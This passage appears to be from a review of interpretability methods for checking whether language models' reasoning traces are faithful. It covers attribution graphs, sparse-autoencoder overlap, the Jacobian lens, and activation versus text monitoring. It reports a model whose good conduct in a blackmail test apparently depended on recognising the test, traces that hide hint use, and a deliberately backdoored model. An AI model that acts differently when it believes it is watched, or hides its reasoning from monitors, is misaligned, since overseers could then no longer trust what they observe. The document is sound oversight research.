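3. Reduce the graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features are active in each layer, how strongly they are active, how densely they are connected, and how confident the model is about the next token.
4. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step is correct.

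The classifier receives neither the text of the step nor the labels of the features. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the share of correct steps the classifier would flag if set to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

| Task | Wrong steps in the data | AUROC, graph | AUROC, best baseline | Correct steps flagged |
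|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K word problems | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but not enough for a practical detector. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and a detector that caught 114 of them would also flag more than 3,600 correct steps.

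The baselines used the model's output probabilities or its activations, but not the text of the step. This is a serious omission, because a program can check most arithmetic steps perfectly. The labels came from a larger Llama model that read the text, together with a program for the two artificial tasks. The study therefore can't show that a graph reveals errors that a careful reader would miss. The probes among the baselines may also have been weak. They averaged the activations over a step and scored 53% to 56%, whereas Boppana and colleagues got good results only when the probe learned how much weight to give each token.

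On arithmetic, the measures of how the nodes are connected mattered least, although Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a structural fingerprint of errors. Leaving out these measures lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3%. The classifier still scored 86.0% on arithmetic when it used graphs drawn just before the model wrote each step, and on GSM8K these graphs worked as well as ones drawn afterwards. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting that the next step is difficult.

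The fingerprints transferred poorly between tasks, so they don't seem to be a general sign of bad reasoning. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, worse than the best baseline, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on true-or-false expressions, worse than guessing. A single classifier trained on all three tasks came close to the specialised ones on arithmetic and GSM8K, so the method can cover several kinds of error if its training data include them.

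The graph was more useful for explaining a particular mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, multiplying too early. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

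Here the trace may well have been a faithful record of a mistake, since the model wrote the wrong multiplication and used its result. A reader could find the error without a graph, but the text doesn't explain why the model multiplied first. The researchers used the graph to find a part of the network they could change to prevent the mistake. Two hand-picked cases don't show how often such a repair works.

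### A concept can be active without being used

Reading or writing a word is enough to activate features related to it, so finding an active feature for a concept in the trace doesn't show that the model used that concept to reach its answer. In the triangle problem, the recalling model writes 13 in step 5, so it may well have features for 13 active when it answers, although its answer of 30 comes from memory. To find out whether the model used a concept, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answer changes.

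Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, made a similar comparison between two runs of the same model. In one, the model answers a question directly. In the other, it answers after writing a trace. The researchers broke down the vector at the answer position in each run with a sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs a vector instead of imitating an MLP. They then took the features active in both runs, subtracted their contribution from the direct run, and measured how much the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

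$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}')$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ is the original vector and $\mathbf{r}'$ is the vector without the shared features. If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, $\Delta p$ is 0.50.

The experiments covered five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Removing the features shared by both runs had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none, so the shared features matter as a group. But the degree of overlap in a given case poorly predicted the size of the effect. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median effect, compared with 50% by chance. The effect also depended heavily on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta p$ differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

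The main experiments compare one set of activations with another, and only the case studies use the text of the trace. In one case study, about the decline of Chinese folk art, some of the shared features matched ideas in the trace. Across the case studies, some influential features matched nothing in the text, and the model also wrote things that matched none of the most active features. These comparisons rely on automatic descriptions of features, which Paulo and Belrose found too vague to predict when a feature is active.

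Wang and colleagues call $\Delta p$ a measure of causal faithfulness, but a high value doesn't show that the trace affected the answer. They include only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. The recalling model gets 30 both ways and could well use the same features each time, so it might score highly even though its steps had no effect on its answer. The measure shows that an answer depends on features that are also active after the trace. Finding out whether the answer depended on the trace itself requires the editing and resampling tests.

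### Words the model could have written

Another approach is to turn activations into words and compare them with the words in the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises experiments with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which finds words that the current activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines it with one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

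$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}, t'}}{\partial h_{\ell, t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would change the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to find the effect a vector tends to have across texts. Multiplying a vector by this average, $J_\ell$, and applying the network's usual conversion into token scores gives a ranked list of words.

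In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ without writing it down. The output was just the sentence, so no reader could have recovered the calculation from it. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

To test whether the words shown by the lens affect the model's answers, the researchers swapped the internal patterns for those words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. These changes are evidence that the patterns influence the answers, which a match between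 text and activations alone does not show.

The researchers call the combinations of these patterns the J-space. Only a few dozen concepts are active in it at once, and it makes up under 10% of the network's internal activity. When they removed its most active contents throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. So the part of the computation that can be put into words with the lens seems especially important for the tasks people would expect a written reasoning trace to explain.

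But the lens misses other ways a model uses information. After a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal state made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish, so the language must also have been represented in a form that the replacement didn't change. The paper describes the lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

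A list of words can also be hard to interpret. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, before it had written anything. Yet Anthropic reports that this model never threatens blackmail in the test, so a monitor that flagged the word "blackmail" would have raised a false alarm. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. A developer might not learn this from the output, and the intervention is stronger evidence for it than the words alone.

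### Why circuits are hard to follow through a long trace

Boppana and colleagues point out that most interpretability tools examine single tokens or individual layers and scale poorly to long texts. Attribution graphs scale poorly partly because they grow so large. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 235 active features per token. A 5,000-token trace would have over a million active features, and attention can carry information from any of them to the last token. Explaining every token would also take 5,000 graphs.

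Zhao and colleagues limited the computation by drawing one graph per step, with at most 4,096 features. They still consider their method too computationally demanding for practical use, and training the transcoders for their 8-billion-parameter model took 32 high-end processors. They chose a model without reasoning training because searching and backtracking would have made individual steps harder to study, so their results provide little evidence about the traces that current reasoning models write.

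Faster computers would solve only part of the problem. A later step uses an earlier one through attention, and attribution graphs don't explain attention. Sampling adds another gap because, if a model gives "but" and "so" equal probabilities, chance decides which one it writes, and the rest of the trace may depend on that word.

Probes avoid this difficulty by answering a much narrower question, so the table lists them separately.

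| | Reading the trace | Training a probe | Drawing an attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | The written route from question to answer | One chosen property, such as the answer the model will give | How features made one token likely |
| Span | The whole trace, often thousands of tokens | Any part of the trace | One token, given all the text before it |
| Test of success | Edits, hint tests, or a monitor's predictions | Accuracy on new cases | Replacement fidelity, and changes to features in the original model |
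| What passing shows | The steps affect the answer, or the text predicts a behaviour | The activations contain information about the property | The features affect the token roughly as predicted |
| What it leaves open | Influences the model didn't write down | Whether and how the model uses the information | Attention, error terms, and how thousands of tokens fit together |
| Cost | Low for reading, high for resampling | Labelled examples and access to activations, then low | High, including transcoders for every layer and work by hand |

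### Whether monitoring should rest on internal states

The argument for monitoring internal states is that written reasoning can't be a complete record of what the network computes. The network processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and may already have done the computation that a monitor would want to catch. Each later pass also computes far more than one token can record. Developers could train a model to put more of its reasoning into words, or avoid architectures that let it reason at length without writing, but the text would still be incomplete. If a model learned to hide its reasons, the text wouldn't reveal them. On this view, reliable monitoring will eventually have to use the activations.

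*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formally compares a monitor that has the prompt and the trace with one that also has the activations. An ideal monitor can't do worse with the activations, because it could ignore them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced a model, neither the trace nor the answer acknowledged the hint. The paper suggests that monitoring activations may be needed for these cases, but it doesn't demonstrate that this would work.

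*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites some direct evidence from recent studies, which found that probes recover more information than monitors reading the corresponding text. It also cites work by Ramjee on a model that, like Coconut, reasons in vectors and so has no written trace to monitor. The model had deliberately been given a hidden harmful behaviour, and a probe detected the misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless.

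The present tools for reading a network's internal state may not be good enough, since more information doesn't help if nobody knows how to interpret it. A probe needs labelled examples of the property it is meant to detect. The probes in *Reasoning Theater* predict a choice among four options, and they would not detect a plan to copy the model's weights to another computer. Someone reading a trace can notice a problem that nobody thought to look for, as researchers did when they found faulty evaluations by reading traces. The Jacobian lens also produces words that nobody chose in advance, but a list of single words is less informative than sentences, which show how the words relate.

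Reading the trace also works best on harder questions, where the case for monitoring it is strongest. For R1, the probe had a large advantage over the text on questions that mostly require recall, but on harder questions this advantage grew little, if at all, as the model worked through them. This fits METR's results with complex clues and supports looking for long harmful plans in the text. Giving up this source of evidence before something better is available would be a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces are a reason to develop alternatives while the text is still informative.

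To check for a simple influence, such as whether a note in a patient's file affected a diagnosis, a hospital may do best to run the model with and without the note before examining its written reasoning or activations. Activations would become useful next, if the developer wants to know how the note affected the diagnosis and whether the same mechanism is likely to affect other patients.
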